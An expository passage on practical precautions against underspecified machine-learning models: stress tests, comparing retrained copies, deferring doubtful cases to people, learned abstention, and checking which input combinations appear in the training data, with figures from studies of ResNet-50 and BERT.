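The most direct precaution is a stress test that matches the expected change in use. A hospital buying a new camera can test the model on images from that camera. Developers can also compare results for different groups of people, or change one feature of an input and check that the output responds correctly, as McCoy and colleagues did by swapping subject and object. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) argue that some extra information of this kind is necessary, because in-distribution accuracy alone cannot identify the model that will do best on out-of-distribution data.

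A stress test covers only the changes its designers thought to include. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, a copy's accuracy on one type of image corruption hardly predicted its accuracy on another, so a copy that passes a test for blur may still do poorly on pixelated images.

Comparing copies of a model trained with different random seeds can flag doubtful predictions, even on unlabelled inputs. D'Amour and colleagues found that two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images. But changing the seed finds only some of the models that fit the training data. Teney and colleagues find a wider range by adding a penalty that makes models respond to different features of the input. For questions about photographs, they obtained three models that gave the same answers on most in-distribution data but relied on different parts of the picture.

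Models can also agree on a wrong answer. All 100 copies of BERT were wrong on the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary test examples, and every additive model that fits the weather data makes the same prediction for a warm, wet day, whether or not it is correct. Similarly, several answers sampled from a single model can agree even when the task is underspecified. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), language models wrote ten programs for each incomplete task description. For 50% to 73% of these tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, all ten programs did the same thing, so comparing them would not reveal that the description was incomplete.

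Retraining a large model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so developers may repeat only the fine-tuning, which misses any variation that comes from pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The pretraining run partly determined how strongly the resulting models associated occupations with gender.

A system can pass doubtful cases to a person instead of answering. Suppose the BERT classifier answered only when all 100 copies agreed. Based on McCoy and colleagues' counts, it would have answered at most 72% of the ordinary test examples, and at least 92.5% of its answers would have been right, compared with about 84% for a single copy. The remaining errors would be those that all 100 copies share, which this rule cannot detect.

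A network can also learn when to abstain, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments with noisy images. But the decision to abstain is also fitted to training data, so it may be as unreliable on unfamiliar inputs as the network's answers.

The last precaution is to check the training data instead of the model. For a table with a few variables, an analyst can list the combinations that occur in the training data and flag any new input whose combination is missing. This would have flagged the warm, wet days before anyone used the model on the east coast, even if every retrained copy made the same predictions for them. The list should include how often each combination occurs, since a single recorded day is weak evidence.

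Such a check covers only recorded variables. It would miss a new camera if the data did not record which camera was used, and text and photographs have no agreed list of variables. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A thousand yes-or-no features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so in practice an analyst can check only small groups of features. A missing combination shows only that the data do not settle the answer directly, and the model may still be right, as models often were in Li and colleagues' tests on materials with unfamiliar elements.
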